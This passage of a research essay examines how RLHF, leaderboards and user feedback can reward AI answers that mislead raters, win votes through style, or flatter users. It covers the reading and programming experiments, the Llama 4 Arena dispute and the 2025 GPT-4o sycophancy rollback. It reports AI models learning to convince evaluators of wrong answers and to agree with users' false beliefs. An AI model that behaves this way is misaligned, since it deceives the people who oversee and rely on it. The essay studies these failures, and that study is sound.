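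Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study in their rerun, so nobody knows whether the corrected AI's remaining errors were more convincing than before. When they cut the passages again but kept their other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, but they no longer saw what they call reward hacking, in which the training reward rises while accuracy falls. An AI that kept guessing but argued more persuasively would not meet that definition, so this run is weak evidence about persuasion. It does suggest that the original result depended on the choice of AI or on the prompts, as well as on the missing text.

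According to Chandna and colleagues, the original team replied that the information was limited by design, because real evaluators also judge with incomplete evidence. This reply has some merit. Reading one of the passages at 250 words a minute would take about 15 minutes, and the evaluators had three. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024), a theoretical paper, makes a similar case by proving that failures can arise when people give feedback on only part of what happened, since an AI can then make its performance look better than it was. It cites the reading and programming experiments as evidence.

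However, a hurried evaluator can still search the passage for a quotation, and a reward model without the passage can't. The paper also doesn't discuss the restriction. Its appendix doesn't list a passage among the reward models' inputs, but it omits the passage from the AI's inputs too, even though the AI was given part of it. Readers therefore can't tell from the appendix how much of the passage each was given.

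I find the criticism convincing for the reading task. In the original runs, neither the AI nor its reward model could find out the answer, which is an extreme version of a rater having to judge by outward signs. We can therefore learn little from these runs about whether raters who have some evidence would still prefer the more authoritative answer.

The programming result is more reliable, because passing two tests is some evidence that a program works. But Chandna and colleagues found that the software cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited each program to 384 tokens. The limit may have pushed the AI towards dense code, which would explain some of the unreadability regardless of what raters overlook. They did not rerun the programming experiment.

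### How weak checks could produce convincing errors

Raters can approve a larger share of wrong answers after training even if they are just as careful as before and don't care how an answer sounds. Suppose an AI gives 100 wrong answers, 50 with obvious errors and 50 with subtle ones. Raters approve 10% of the obvious errors and 70% of the subtle ones, so they approve 5 + 35 = 40 wrong answers. If training then makes the mix of wrong answers match the mix that raters approved, 35 out of every 40 wrong answers, or 87.5%, will have subtle errors. The same raters will then approve 62.5% of wrong answers, up from 40%.

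The false positive rate in this example rose from 40% to 62.5%, about as much as in the reading runs. This is the selection term of Price's equation, with approval as fitness. The subtle errors might have been hard to spot because they sounded authoritative, but they might equally have been hidden in a long calculation.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, applies the same reasoning to AI agents that do safety research. It argues that optimising research for human approval concentrates errors where reviewers are least likely to catch them. It accepts that many of the errors current systems make are still fairly easy to spot. Its main concern is tasks where human judgement is systematically flawed and nobody can safely wait to see whether a conclusion was right.

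This kind of selection isn't inevitable, though. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained small AI models on programming problems using either the roughly three tests that came with each problem or a larger set of about 105. Faulty programs often passed the small sets. In the main experiment, about 48% of the rewarded programs that failed the larger set were definitely wrong, while the rest included cases where the tests were at fault.

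But the share of these false positives stayed level from the start of training. Untrained models already produced the same wrong outputs. On new problems, the AI trained with weak tests did only 0.2 percentage points worse than the one trained with strong tests. Zhang concludes that the weak tests rewarded mistakes the AI was already making and did not teach it to exploit the tests.

Zhang's study is a useful counterexample to the idea that any flaw in the checking will get worse. It does not replicate the 2024 programming experiment, which used a larger AI, harder problems and only the two simplest tests. It also had no human raters, so it did not measure whether the programs became harder for people to judge.

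### Time limits and answers that are hard to follow

An AI's answers can become harder to check even when its reward doesn't depend on convincing anyone. In the OpenAI study *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained an AI on grade-school maths and rewarded it only for correct final answers. Its solutions got longer because it solved each problem in several ways, and late in training they became largely unintelligible. Contractors with 45 seconds per solution judged them less accurately and more slowly than solutions from before training.

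This result doesn't necessarily conflict with the control in which Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness and people were misled far less, because the two studies counted different errors. Wen and colleagues counted wrong answers that people accepted, while Kirchner and colleagues counted every misjudgement, including correct solutions that contractors rejected. It helps to report these two kinds of mistake separately, because people who can't follow a solution may make both, whereas a preference for authority should mainly produce mistakes in one direction.

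Kirchner and colleagues also trained an AI by deliberately rewarding it for wrong solutions that a smaller AI would accept. Over several rounds its errors became subtler and contractors caught fewer of them, although the researchers warn that this part of the human study had design flaws. The result shows that arguments that fool a small AI can also fool people in a hurry, which the reading experiment depended on.

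None of these studies compared different time limits, so they can't show how many of the raters' errors came from a lack of time. *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (2026) varied the time available and found that participants with sufficient time were better at evaluating relevance, trustworthiness and stance. Even with sufficient time, those who could use an AI throughout scored 34.0% on trustworthiness, compared with 44.3% for those without one. This suggests that longer limits would reduce raters' errors without removing them, especially if raters rely on the AI they are supposed to be checking, though the study wasn't about rating AI answers.

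### Newer models

The 2024 experiments used Llama 2 7B and DeepSeek-Coder 7B, which are far weaker than current assistants, so their error rates are mostly of historical interest. In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) asked whether explanations from newer models help a rater tell right answers from wrong ones. Over successive stages of training, two open models became much more accurate, but their explanations did not become consistently more useful for catching errors.

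Preference training seems to have made Tulu 3.1 8B's explanations less helpful for catching wrong answers. On grade-school maths, Zhu and colleagues looked at wrong answers that raters had misjudged when they saw only the answer. Seeing the explanation led raters to the correct verdict in 71.7% of these cases before preference training and in 60.2% afterwards. Larger models, including DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-4, also tended to do worse on the overall measure than models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, mainly because raters caught fewer of their errors.

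Some of this may be due to the questions. A more accurate AI gets fewer easy questions wrong, so its remaining errors may be harder to spot however it explains them. Wen and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing only questions that both versions got wrong. The newer study used AI models as raters and checked them against 19 undergraduates, who judged 83.6% of a small set of maths answers correctly without an explanation and 80.9% with one. The difference and the group were both small, but there is no sign that the explanations helped.

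In the same study, Zhu and colleagues indirectly tested whether a professional style misleads raters. They had an AI rewrite explanations with clearer structure and more formal wording while keeping the answer the same. On a scale where 0.5 means chance and 1 means perfect judgement, this changed the AI raters' scores by between −0.040 and +0.029, with no consistent direction. Rewriting the explanations in simpler language lowered scores more on grade-school maths, by up to 0.080. If a professional style were what got wrong answers past these raters, the professional version should have lowered scores the most. Human raters might respond differently, and nobody seems to have repeated the 2024 human study with a current assistant and a reward model that can see the evidence.

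## Public votes, leaderboards and imitation of leading models

When people rate AI answers without knowing which AI wrote them, reputation can't influence their ratings, so their votes can't be prestige-biased copying in the strict sense. Such copying becomes possible when a leaderboard publishes the vote totals next to the AIs' names, because its readers can then favor the AIs that most voters preferred.

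### What people reward when the source is hidden

PRISM is a public dataset of ratings from late 2023. Participants first rated from 0 to 100 how important various qualities were to them in an AI's answers. Each then held about six conversations, in which up to four AI models answered the opening message, and scored every answer from 1 to 100. Chen and colleagues analysed 29,347 answers from 21 models, with scores from 1,396 people.

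Survey respondents gave their highest ratings to helpfulness (89.6 on average) and factuality (88.7). To test whether people rewarded what they said they valued, Chen and colleagues used a computer to measure twelve features of each answer. Seven were stand-ins for qualities in the survey, and the other five, including length, formatting and refusal wording, were not covered by it.

Among answers to the same message, those one standard deviation longer scored 5.6 points higher. Lists and headings were associated with 1.9 more points, and refusals or disclaimers with 2.1 fewer. Among the stand-ins, the one for relevance to the message had the largest weight (3.7 points) and the one for safety had almost none. Together, the five features that nobody had asked about explained at least as much of the variation in scores as the seven stand-ins.

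The analysis used the number of numerals and capitalised words per hundred words as a stand-in for factuality. A sentence that dates the Battle of Hastings to 1492 therefore scores the same as one that dates it to 1066. Because the analysis could not distinguish a rater who checked every date from one who ignored accuracy, it does not show that people say they want facts but actually reward length.

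The measure also had little to do with what participants perceived. After each conversation, they rated how factual and informative their preferred answer was. These ratings were almost unrelated to numerals and capital letters, but rose slightly with length. The lens model, in which people infer hidden qualities from visible cues, suggests that participants may have taken length as a sign of factuality and rewarded it because they were trying to reward facts. A halo effect could produce the same pattern, since participants rated the answer after choosing it and may have found it factual because they liked it.

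Stated priorities predicted scores better when Chen and colleagues used other people's impressions of the AIs instead of text measures. They calculated how strong half of the participants found each AI on each quality, then examined the other half's scores. People who said they cared more about a quality gave higher scores to AIs that others had found strong on it. This pattern disappeared when the researchers paired each priority with the wrong quality.

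The stated priorities were therefore informative, but other people's impressions of factuality are not a check of the facts either. If a confident tone misleads most people, an AI with that tone will seem factual to both halves of the sample.

### Ratings without a preference behind them

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many ratings don't express a stable preference. They start from survey research by Philip Converse, who reported in 1964 that people who answered the same political question months apart often gave nearly random answers, as if they had no opinion and had made one up to be cooperative. Ghafouri and colleagues call such responses non-attitudes and distinguish them from preferences that people construct on the spot from whatever stands out, and from disagreements about what a word such as "helpful" means.

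They tested the idea on PRISM and a second dataset. When they removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on harmfulness changed for 18.6% of prompts. Removing any group of raters would flip some close verdicts, so it matters more that the inconsistency was skewed in a particular direction.

Random votes alone would not make an AI more assertive. Suppose 60 of 100 raters know enough to judge, and 80% of them pick the correct answer. If the other 40 guess, the correct answer gets about 48 + 20 = 68 votes. If those 40 all choose the wrong answer because it is neatly laid out or sounds confident, the correct answer gets 48 votes and loses. Preferences that raters form from whatever stands out can therefore change what an AI learns, even if they defer to nobody.

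The argument is strongest for questions about values. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that raters probably have real preferences between a clearly good answer and a clearly bad one. It is also hard to tell from a few ratings whether someone's preferences are stable. Chen and colleagues randomly split each person's conversations in half and estimated from each half how much that person valued each feature. The two estimates barely correlated (0.02 on average), but simulated participants with stable differences in taste produced correlations about as low, because six conversations contain so little information about one person.

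### How blind votes become a ranking

Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena and now called Arena, ranks AIs publicly using blind votes. A visitor asks a question, reads answers from two unnamed AIs and votes for one, and the site then reveals their names. Arena uses the Bradley-Terry formula to convert the votes into a score for each AI rather than for each answer. On the usual scale, an AI that leads another by 100 points should win about 64% of the votes between them, and one that leads by 400 points should win about 91%.

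In 2024 LMSYS, the group that then ran the site, wanted to know why a small model called GPT-4o-mini ranked so high. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced "style control", which adds differences between the two answers to the formula:

log-odds that A wins = (strength of A − strength of B) + γ₁ × length + γ₂ × headers + γ₃ × bold text + γ₄ × lists

Each style term is the difference between the two answers' values for a feature, such as length, divided by the sum of those values and then standardised. An answer of 40 tokens therefore counts as much longer than one of 20, while 520 and 500 count as nearly equal. The software estimates the AIs' strengths and the style weights together by finding the values that best predict the votes. It can separate strength from style because the same AI sometimes writes more than its opponent and sometimes less. If an AI tends to win when it writes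 more, those wins are attributed to length rather than to the AI's strength.

Length had a weight of 0.249, over three times the other three weights combined. Between equally strong AIs with equal formatting, an answer one standard deviation longer would win about 56% of the time. Some ranks changed considerably:

| AI model | Original rank | Controlling for length | Controlling for formatting | Controlling for both |
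|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

LMSYS warned that length could correlate with real quality. For example, an AI that works through a reasoning problem step by step will write more and also get more answers right, so style control would underrate it.

Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, tested whether such adjustments make a ranking more accurate. They used 137,293 votes from Compar:IA, a French government site that works like Arena and applies style control by default. On the Compar:IA live leaderboard in July 2026, style control moved GPT-5.3 from 47th place to first and Mistral Medium from second to 28th. People who already believe GPT-5.3 is the better model would see this change as a correction.

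Zilinskas and colleagues compared the site's rankings of 38 AI models with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. The raw ranking correlated with the index at 0.72, the ranking adjusted for formatting at 0.70, and the ranking adjusted for formatting, length and language at 0.64. These differences could be due to chance, and neither GPT-5.3 nor Mistral Medium was among the 38 models. Still, there is no sign that adjusting for style makes the rankings a better measure of ability.

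The French votes also fit the prediction that people rely less on stand-ins for quality when they have better evidence. After a single exchange, one standard deviation more bold text was associated with 30% higher odds of winning, compared with 7% in longer conversations, where voters had seen more of what each AI could do. But users chose whether to continue, so the two groups of conversations may differ in other ways.

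### The Llama 4 dispute

In April 2025 an experimental version of Meta's new model, Llama 4 Maverick, did very well on LMArena, but it was not the version that Meta had released to developers. LMArena said in a statement, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), that Meta "should have made it clearer" that this version was customised to optimise for human preference. LMArena changed its policies and published more than 2,000 of the comparisons. The experimental version's answers were longer and more formatted, with frequent emoticons, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). Neowin reported that the unmodified version ranked below rivals that were months old.

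Meta replied that it experiments with many versions. Despite its title, heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that the rules did not specifically forbid customised versions and that Meta had put "Experimental" in the entry's name. But Meta had not said that the result did not apply to the downloadable model.

The experimental Maverick did not win votes by sounding like an expert. For Arena's *Sentiment Control*, an AI classified the tone of answers. Very positive answers, which were enthusiastic and cheerful, beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Neutral answers, which the AI's instructions described as calm, factual and objective, lost to every other tone except mildly negative. The experimental Maverick dropped in the ranking once the analysis allowed for formatting, tone and emoji.

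If voters mainly rewarded apparent expertise, a calm and factual tone should have done better. This is only weak evidence against the prestige account, because a cheerful answer can also be very assertive. But it suggests that friendliness, like authority, can win votes.

### A rank as a second-order cue

A leaderboard shows developers and users what other people chose. Somebody deciding which AI to try can take a high rank as a second-order cue of competence, meaning a sign that comes from other people's choices.

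Unlike a good hunter's followers, who know whom they are following, Arena's voters compare two answers and learn which AI they preferred only after voting, so they are not deferring to anybody. Blind voting also prevents the snowballing in formal models of influence bias, where early followers attract later ones, so in that respect an Arena rank is a better guide than a crowd.

In the Llama 4 dispute, Meta did not need to fake any votes, and the people who voted for the experimental version presumably preferred its answers. The score became misleading when readers applied it to Maverick, a different version with nearly the same name. Meta's launch text, which Willison also reproduces, encouraged this by advertising the experimental version's score of 1417 in its description of Maverick. Meta evidently expected the score to impress people, but that doesn't show how many chose Maverick because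 of it.

Leaderboard ranks may also affect how developers train their AIs. Zilinskas and colleagues warn that developers who want a high rank have a reason to make answers more conspicuous, because answers with visible formatting win more often. They cannot tell from their data whether developers have done so.

### Copying ChatGPT's manner

Developers can copy a leading AI directly by training their own model on its answers. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned language models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's output.

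Crowd workers rated about 70% of the imitations' answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. But on tests of factual knowledge and programming, the imitations were hardly better than the models they started from, except on tasks that the copied answers covered heavily. Training on more copied answers did little to close the gap, while starting from a larger model helped considerably. The imitations had learned ChatGPT's structure and assured tone, but not most of its knowledge.

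The imitating models resemble a novice who copies a great hunter's walk and way of talking but still can't track an animal. The cause is partly technical, since a fairly small amount of fine-tuning can change how a model writes much more easily than it can add knowledge. These were also small models from 2023, so the results are weak evidence of how much a developer could gain today by using more data to copy a leading AI.

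In this study, prestige can explain at most the developers' decision to imitate ChatGPT, not the crowd workers' preference for the imitations. The workers judged unlabelled answers, so ChatGPT's reputation could not have made them favour the imitations. They liked the manner of the answers, or took it as a sign of quality. The developers knew which model they were copying, but ChatGPT also performed well on tests and its answers were easy to collect, so success-biased copying or convenience would explain their choice just as well. Prestige would be a better explanation if developers had copied a famous AI when a less famous one with equally available answers did better on tests.

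Imitation can also weaken the link between rank and ability. If the leading models' style wins votes and is easy to copy, weaker AIs can rise in the ranking by adopting it.

### The same text under different names

The most direct test of whether a source's reputation matters is to keep a text the same and change its apparent author. A 2022 experiment by Huber and colleagues did this with academic referees. *Same Text, Different Filename* (Popov, 2026) reports that the referees rated a paper as more novel, more relevant and more clearly written when it carried a Nobel laureate's name.

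A referee who can't easily judge novelty might sensibly expect more of it from a laureate. But she can see for herself whether the text is clear, so the higher ratings for clarity look more like a halo effect than a judgement about who is worth learning from. By contrast, famous names made no significant difference in Acerbi and Tehrani's study of quotations.

In *Label Over Logic?*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) provide evidence on missed errors. They asked 505 people in the United States to rate the logic of 32 comments on news stories. Half the comments contained a fallacy. Each participant saw all the comments with the same description of their source, or with no description. The table shows the average ratings of the flawed comments on a five-point scale.

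| Description of the source | Rating of flawed comments |
|---|---|
| Human with AI assistance | 3.37 |
| Human | 3.35 |
| AI with human assistance | 2.59 |
| AI | 2.53 |
| None | 2.40 |

The descriptions made little difference to the ratings of sound comments, so they mainly affected how severely people judged bad reasoning. People who believed humans had written the comments, with or without AI assistance, also finished about three minutes sooner, which suggests they checked less carefully.

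This effect is large, but prestige probably doesn't explain it. Nothing suggested that the human commenters were experts or that anybody respected them. Participants may simply have read a comment more charitably when they thought a person wrote it. Raters in preference training usually know that an AI wrote the answers, and in this experiment, participants who believed an AI was the author were among the stricter judges.

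Researchers have run more of these experiments on AI judges, which developers use to replace some human ratings. These judges may have learned from human writing that some sources deserve more trust, even though they did not evolve as humans did. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) had six AI models choose between two answers, then swapped the labels saying where each answer came from. When the labels on answers to factual questions named "a human expert in the field" and an unknown source, swapping them changed how often GPT-4o picked the first answer by 18 percentage points. The change was 7 points when the label named an ordinary human instead of the expert. GPT-4o never mentioned these labels when it explained its choices.

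Bajaj and Tiganj (2026), in *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, told four AI models how a group of experts, friends or other AIs had answered a yes-or-no question. On reading questions, the models followed nine AIs to a wrong answer 16% of the time, and nine experts 36.5% of the time. Nine friends had about as much influence as nine AIs. In a second experiment, one expert and one AI disagreed. The models rarely changed their original answers, but when they did, 91% of the changes on reading questions were to the expert's answer.

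These results may reflect sensible reasoning from false information. The experimenters made every group right only half the time, but the AI models had no information about this, and nine real experts who agree are usually worth listening to. The label "expert" is also a first-order cue, like a job title. Group size is closer to a conformity cue, because it shows how many people gave an answer, not how many defer to the person who gave it.

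Experiments on scientific papers manipulate prestige in its everyday sense by changing the institution a paper is said to come from. *When AI reviews science* (2026) describes an experiment in which AI referees scored identical papers 0.25 points higher on average when the instructions said the paper came from a "world-leading lab", and 0.72 points lower when they said it came from a "lesser-known institution". *Prestige over merit* (2025) reports that an AI reviewer gave identical manuscripts lower quality scores when they were attributed to less prestigious institutions, in every field studied.

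The names of AI products can also affect how text is judged. In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025), Gemini's preference for text labelled as Claude's rose from 11% to 51% when the researchers changed the labels. Of these experiments, this is the closest to a choice based on an AI's reputation, but it tested an AI judge, not a person choosing a product.

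Newer AI judges seem less sensitive to names, at least on average. Popov gave GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon four texts he had written himself, and changed only the filename. Adding a person's or an AI's name usually moved scores by only 0.1 to 0.2 points out of 10. But the effect varied widely between texts. Claude scored one text 0.75 points higher when the filename credited Claude instead of a rival AI, and another 0.56 points lower. None of the names stood for an expert or a famous institution, so the results don't show whether newer judges still favour prestigious sources.

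The style of a text may matter more to AI judges than the name on it. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that AI judges strongly favoured their own answers to medical questions when they couldn't see who had written each answer. The preference shrank by only about 8% when they could.

### Do users and developers follow the leader?

Users and developers can see names and ranks, so prestige has more opportunity to influence them than it has to influence blind raters. The experiments with labels suggest that this information can change how people judge the same text. But the best human evidence is about Nobel laureates and anonymous commenters, and none of these experiments varied an AI's rank or number of users. The main reason to think people choose AIs by prestige is therefore that they have the opportunity to do so. The few examples, such as Meta's announcement, have other explanations.

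A direct test would give everyone the same AI but show each person a randomly chosen rank for it. After a few days, the experimenter would tell half of them that the rank belonged to a different version, as happened with Maverick. Anyone who had treated the rank as ordinary evidence should then stop relying on it. If people in this half who had been shown a high rank still rated the AI more favourably than those shown a low one, that would suggest an automatic bias, although the experimenter would also have to rule out a halo effect from their first impressions.

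## The 2025 GPT-4o update and the reward for agreement

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT so flattering that the company withdrew it within days. Part of the training had rewarded answers that users approved of. The case fits poorly with the prestige account, in which people favour those who seem to know best, because the updated ChatGPT deferred to its users and the people who tried it before the release liked it.

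### What changed in training

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company updated GPT-4o, the AI model that ChatGPT ran on at the time. OpenAI first trained the model on examples of ideal answers, then used reinforcement learning with reward signals that reflected, among other things, whether answers were correct, helpful and safe, and whether users liked them. The weight on each signal affects how the model behaves.

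The April update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including fresher data and changes to ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations. It also added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check". The thumbs data probably made this worse, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

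A small change in the weights given to reward signals can make a model much more likely to flatter. Suppose the main signal scores a candid answer one point above a flattering one, and the thumbs signal does the reverse. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the candid answer leads by 0.2. With weights of 0.45 and 0.55, the flattering answer leads by 0.1. If the base policy gives each kind of answer half the time and the optimisation strength is 5, ideal training produces 27% flattering answers with the first set of weights and 62% with the second.

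OpenAI's accounts do not give the real weights or compare the update with a version trained without the thumbs data, so it is unclear how much of the flattery came from users' approval. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. It also described thumbs data as a normal part of teaching its models, so the April change may have been in how training used this feedback.

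### Why OpenAI released it

OpenAI's automated tests of the update generally looked good, and the small number of users who received it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the AI's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy. None of the tests OpenAI required before a release measured sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for a while.

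The company therefore had to weigh a few testers' impressions against users' approval. It went with the users, which it later called "the wrong call". The A/B test was a poor check on this update because it measured some of the same signals that training had used for reward, including thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, so a model that had learned to win approval would tend to pass.

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Besides flattering people, the new version validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. On Sunday night OpenAI tried to reduce the problem by changing the system prompt, the instructions the AI receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The company promised to test for sycophancy before future releases and to let behavioural problems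 block a release even when A/B tests look good.

### How often reward models favour agreement

In 2023, two years before the update, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues studied preference data to see which features of an answer predicted that people would prefer it. According to Shapira and colleagues' summary, answers that matched the user's beliefs were more likely to be preferred, even after the analysis controlled for truthfulness and other qualities. Sharma's team also published a set of test questions in which a user suggests an answer or challenges the AI's first reply.

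Shapira and colleagues used these questions to measure how often reward models favour agreement. In one example, a user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and adds, "I think the answer is Yes, but I'm really not sure." For each question, they had an AI write 64 answers when told to support the user's view and 64 when told to correct it if it was wrong. Three open reward models trained on human comparisons then scored all 128 answers.

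On roughly 30 to 40% of the questions, the agreeing answers had the higher average score. The share was similar for all three reward models, although the largest had more than ten times as many parameters as the smallest. It was slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier reply with "Are you sure?" On the remaining questions, the reward models mostly scored corrections higher, so they had not simply learned to reward agreement.

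The researchers then tested whether these scores predicted the effect of stronger selection. They used best-of-N selection, drawing N answers from an AI and keeping the one with the highest reward. If 10% of an AI's answers agree with a false belief and those answers always score highest, the AI agrees 10% of the time when N is 1 and 81% when N is 16. In the experiment, raising N increased agreement on questions where agreeing answers had scored higher on average, and reduced it on the others.

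This result is somewhat expected, because a reward model that favors agreement on a question should also pick agreeing answers to it. But the answers in the second test came from a different AI, so the preference was not limited to one AI's way of writing. The second AI also agreed with users more often after preference training than before it.

The 30 to 40% figure is rough for two reasons. First, the instructions to agree may also have made answers more enthusiastic or assertive, and Shapira and colleagues warn that the reward models may have been responding partly to style. Second, some questions had no false belief to correct, such as one in which the user asks for the AI's favourite colour and suggests blue.

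Raters could favour agreement because it seems kinder to the user, or because they share the user's mistake. If the second reason matters, the bias should be strongest when users rate answers to their own questions, as they do with ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Shapira and colleagues conjecture this but do not test it.

They also derive the smallest penalty on agreement that would stop training from making agreement more common on questions with a false premise. It is ln(m₁ ÷ m₀) ÷ β whenever that is positive, where m₁ and m₀ are the averages of exp(β × r) for agreeing and correcting answers. In the earlier example, where every flattering answer scored 0.1 higher, the penalty would be 0.1. The penalty works whatever made raters favour agreement, but it needs a program that can reliably recognise agreement, and the researchers have not trained an AI with it.

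### What people like about an agreeable assistant

In the largest of the recent experiments, reported in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), 804 people imagined themselves in a dispute with someone and read an AI's verdict, and another 800 discussed a real conflict of their own with an AI. In both studies, participants rated sycophantic responses about 9% higher in quality than non-sycophantic ones and said they were about 13% more likely to use the sycophantic AI again. They also trusted it more, both to be capable and to be moral. Those who discussed their own conflicts with it were more convinced that they had been right and less willing to apologise or make amends.

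In the live study, however, the other AI was instructed to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". The results therefore show that people prefer an AI that takes their side to one that condemns them. They do not show that people prefer flattery to a balanced answer.

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, gave GPT-5.4-mini four personas and tested how each behaved. The study included an AI with no special instructions. In one test, the AI judged the same conflict twice, once from each person's side. In another, a simulated user repeatedly challenged its answers to factual questions.

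| Persona | Accepted the user's framing | Cleared both sides of the same conflict | Final accuracy after repeated challenges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 20% | 19% | 82% |
| No special instructions | 50% | 25% | 60% |
| Mildly sycophantic | 59% | 41% | 45% |
| Strongly sycophantic | 72% | 63% | 9% |

Two hundred people then discussed topics such as a four-day working week with one of the personas. They found the objective persona less respectful and less satisfying than each of the others, and trusted it less than the AI with no special instructions. On a five-point scale, it averaged 3.66 for respect, compared with 4.47 for the strongly sycophantic persona. But neither sycophantic persona did significantly better than the AI with no special instructions.

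This resembles what Zhou and colleagues found about confidence, where raters scored doubt lower but did not reward emphatic certainty. People may rate an AI lower for challenging them without rating it higher for more flattery. With only about 50 people per persona, though, the study could have missed a modest gain from flattery. The study also did not separate disagreement from a colder tone. Since people discussed matters of opinion, they were not knowingly choosing wrong answers.

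Users may rate agreement highly because they reasonably take it as a sign of competence. *Media Bias and Reputation*, by the economists Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro, starts from the fact that someone who is unsure how good a source is should think better of it when it reports what they expected. Suppose a user is 80% sure that the answer to a question is yes, and thinks an AI is equally likely to be good (right 90% of the time) or poor (right 60% of the time). For this user, the chance that the AI is good rises from 50% to 57% if it says yes and falls to 37% if it says no. A user who is confident in a wrong answer will therefore rate an accurate AI lower, even if they don't want flattery.

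The higher trust that Cheng and colleagues found fits this explanation. Their participants also described the sycophantic AI as "objective" or "fair" about as often as the other AI. But a third experiment suggests that people mostly choose an agreeable AI for other reasons. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked briefly to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who chose it were more likely than the others to say that their chosen AI had understood them best, but no more likely to say that it had given the most useful advice.

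Even if people infer competence from agreement, this is not prestige bias in the strict sense, because they are judging the AI by their own beliefs. Agreement is at most a first-order cue of competence, and an odd one, because an AI can agree with people who hold opposite beliefs.

### Who flatters whom

In *The evolution of prestige*, learners flatter demonstrators in return for access to them. In *The Big Man Mechanism*, Henrich, Chudek and Boyd (2015) include public praise and deference in conversation among what learners offer.

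A sycophantic AI also offers praise and deference. But if the rater corresponds to the novice and the AI to the hunter, the praise goes in the wrong direction, as if a hunter told novices how well they hunt in the hope that they would follow him.

If the roles are swapped, the AI becomes the learner, which is correct because it does learn from the rater's judgements. But it does not learn by copying how the rater behaves, and it does not need flattery to get access to her, because the developer arranges the ratings. Flattery also distorts what the AI learns, because a rater who enjoys its praise gives less accurate ratings, and the AI has only the ratings to learn from. A hunter who enjoys a novice's praise still shoots in the same way, so the novice can learn just as much by watching him.

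The swapped version does suggest why raters might like deference. If prestigious people have long gained help and gifts from those who deferred to them, people may have evolved to enjoy being deferred to. This explanation would draw on the theory of prestige but would not involve prestige-biased copying, because the rater would be enjoying their own prestige rather than copying someone prestigious.

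Workplace flattery is a simpler parallel. *Too Naïve to Lead* (Rogers, Sezer and Klein, 2024) describes leaders as common targets of flattery, which often benefits the flatterer. An employee who praises a manager before bonuses are due can benefit without learning anything from the manager, as long as the manager likes praise and decides who gets a bonus. Raters have the same kind of power over an AI's training, and reinforcement learning can train an AI to praise them without the AI having any intention to flatter.

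### Can competition for followers explain it?

The best defense of the prestige account is that demonstrators sometimes try to attract learners, in the market for followers that Chellappoo describes. An AI that agrees with its users could then resemble a hunter who attracts learners by being good company.

Evidence about prestigious people partly supports this. Henrich and colleagues quote an early description of the Andaman Islanders, among whom influence came from skill in hunting and warfare, but also from generosity, kindness and an even temper. They also cite research on university sports teams, where prestigious members tended to be kind. The Association for Psychological Science's summary of leadership research, *Dominant Leaders are Bad for Groups. Why Do They Succeed?*, associates prestige with agreeableness and fear of negative evaluation.

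Leaders who depend on prestige may put approval ahead of good judgement. The psychologist Jon Maner tells Kellogg Insight, a publication of Northwestern University's business school, that such leaders "pull their punches" when giving hard feedback and sometimes choose a popular decision over the right one. OpenAI's testers and users encountered similar behaviour in GPT-4o, and OpenAI also competes for users who can go elsewhere.

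Competition can also draw learners away from the best teacher even when they make no mistake. Suppose one hunter's lessons are worth 10 to a novice, but the deference he demands reduces the benefit by 4. Another hunter's lessons are worth 9, and he is pleasant enough that deferring to him reduces the benefit by only 1. The novice gains 6 from the first hunter and 8 from the second, so he should choose the second even if he knows that the first is better. The people who chose the sycophantic AI because it understood them may have made a similar trade. But a rater's job is to say which answer is better, so favoring the AI she would enjoy talking to, though sensible for a user, introduces an error into the ratings.

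This defense works less well for false agreement than for kindness. A hunter can be generous and modest and still tell a novice that his arrow is crooked. If the hunter says it is straight, the novice will miss his next shot and may look for another teacher. The risk of losing learners therefore limits how far a demonstrator can go in pleasing them, provided that they eventually see results. A user who clicks thumbs-up right after reading an answer usually hasn't yet seen the results of relying on it.

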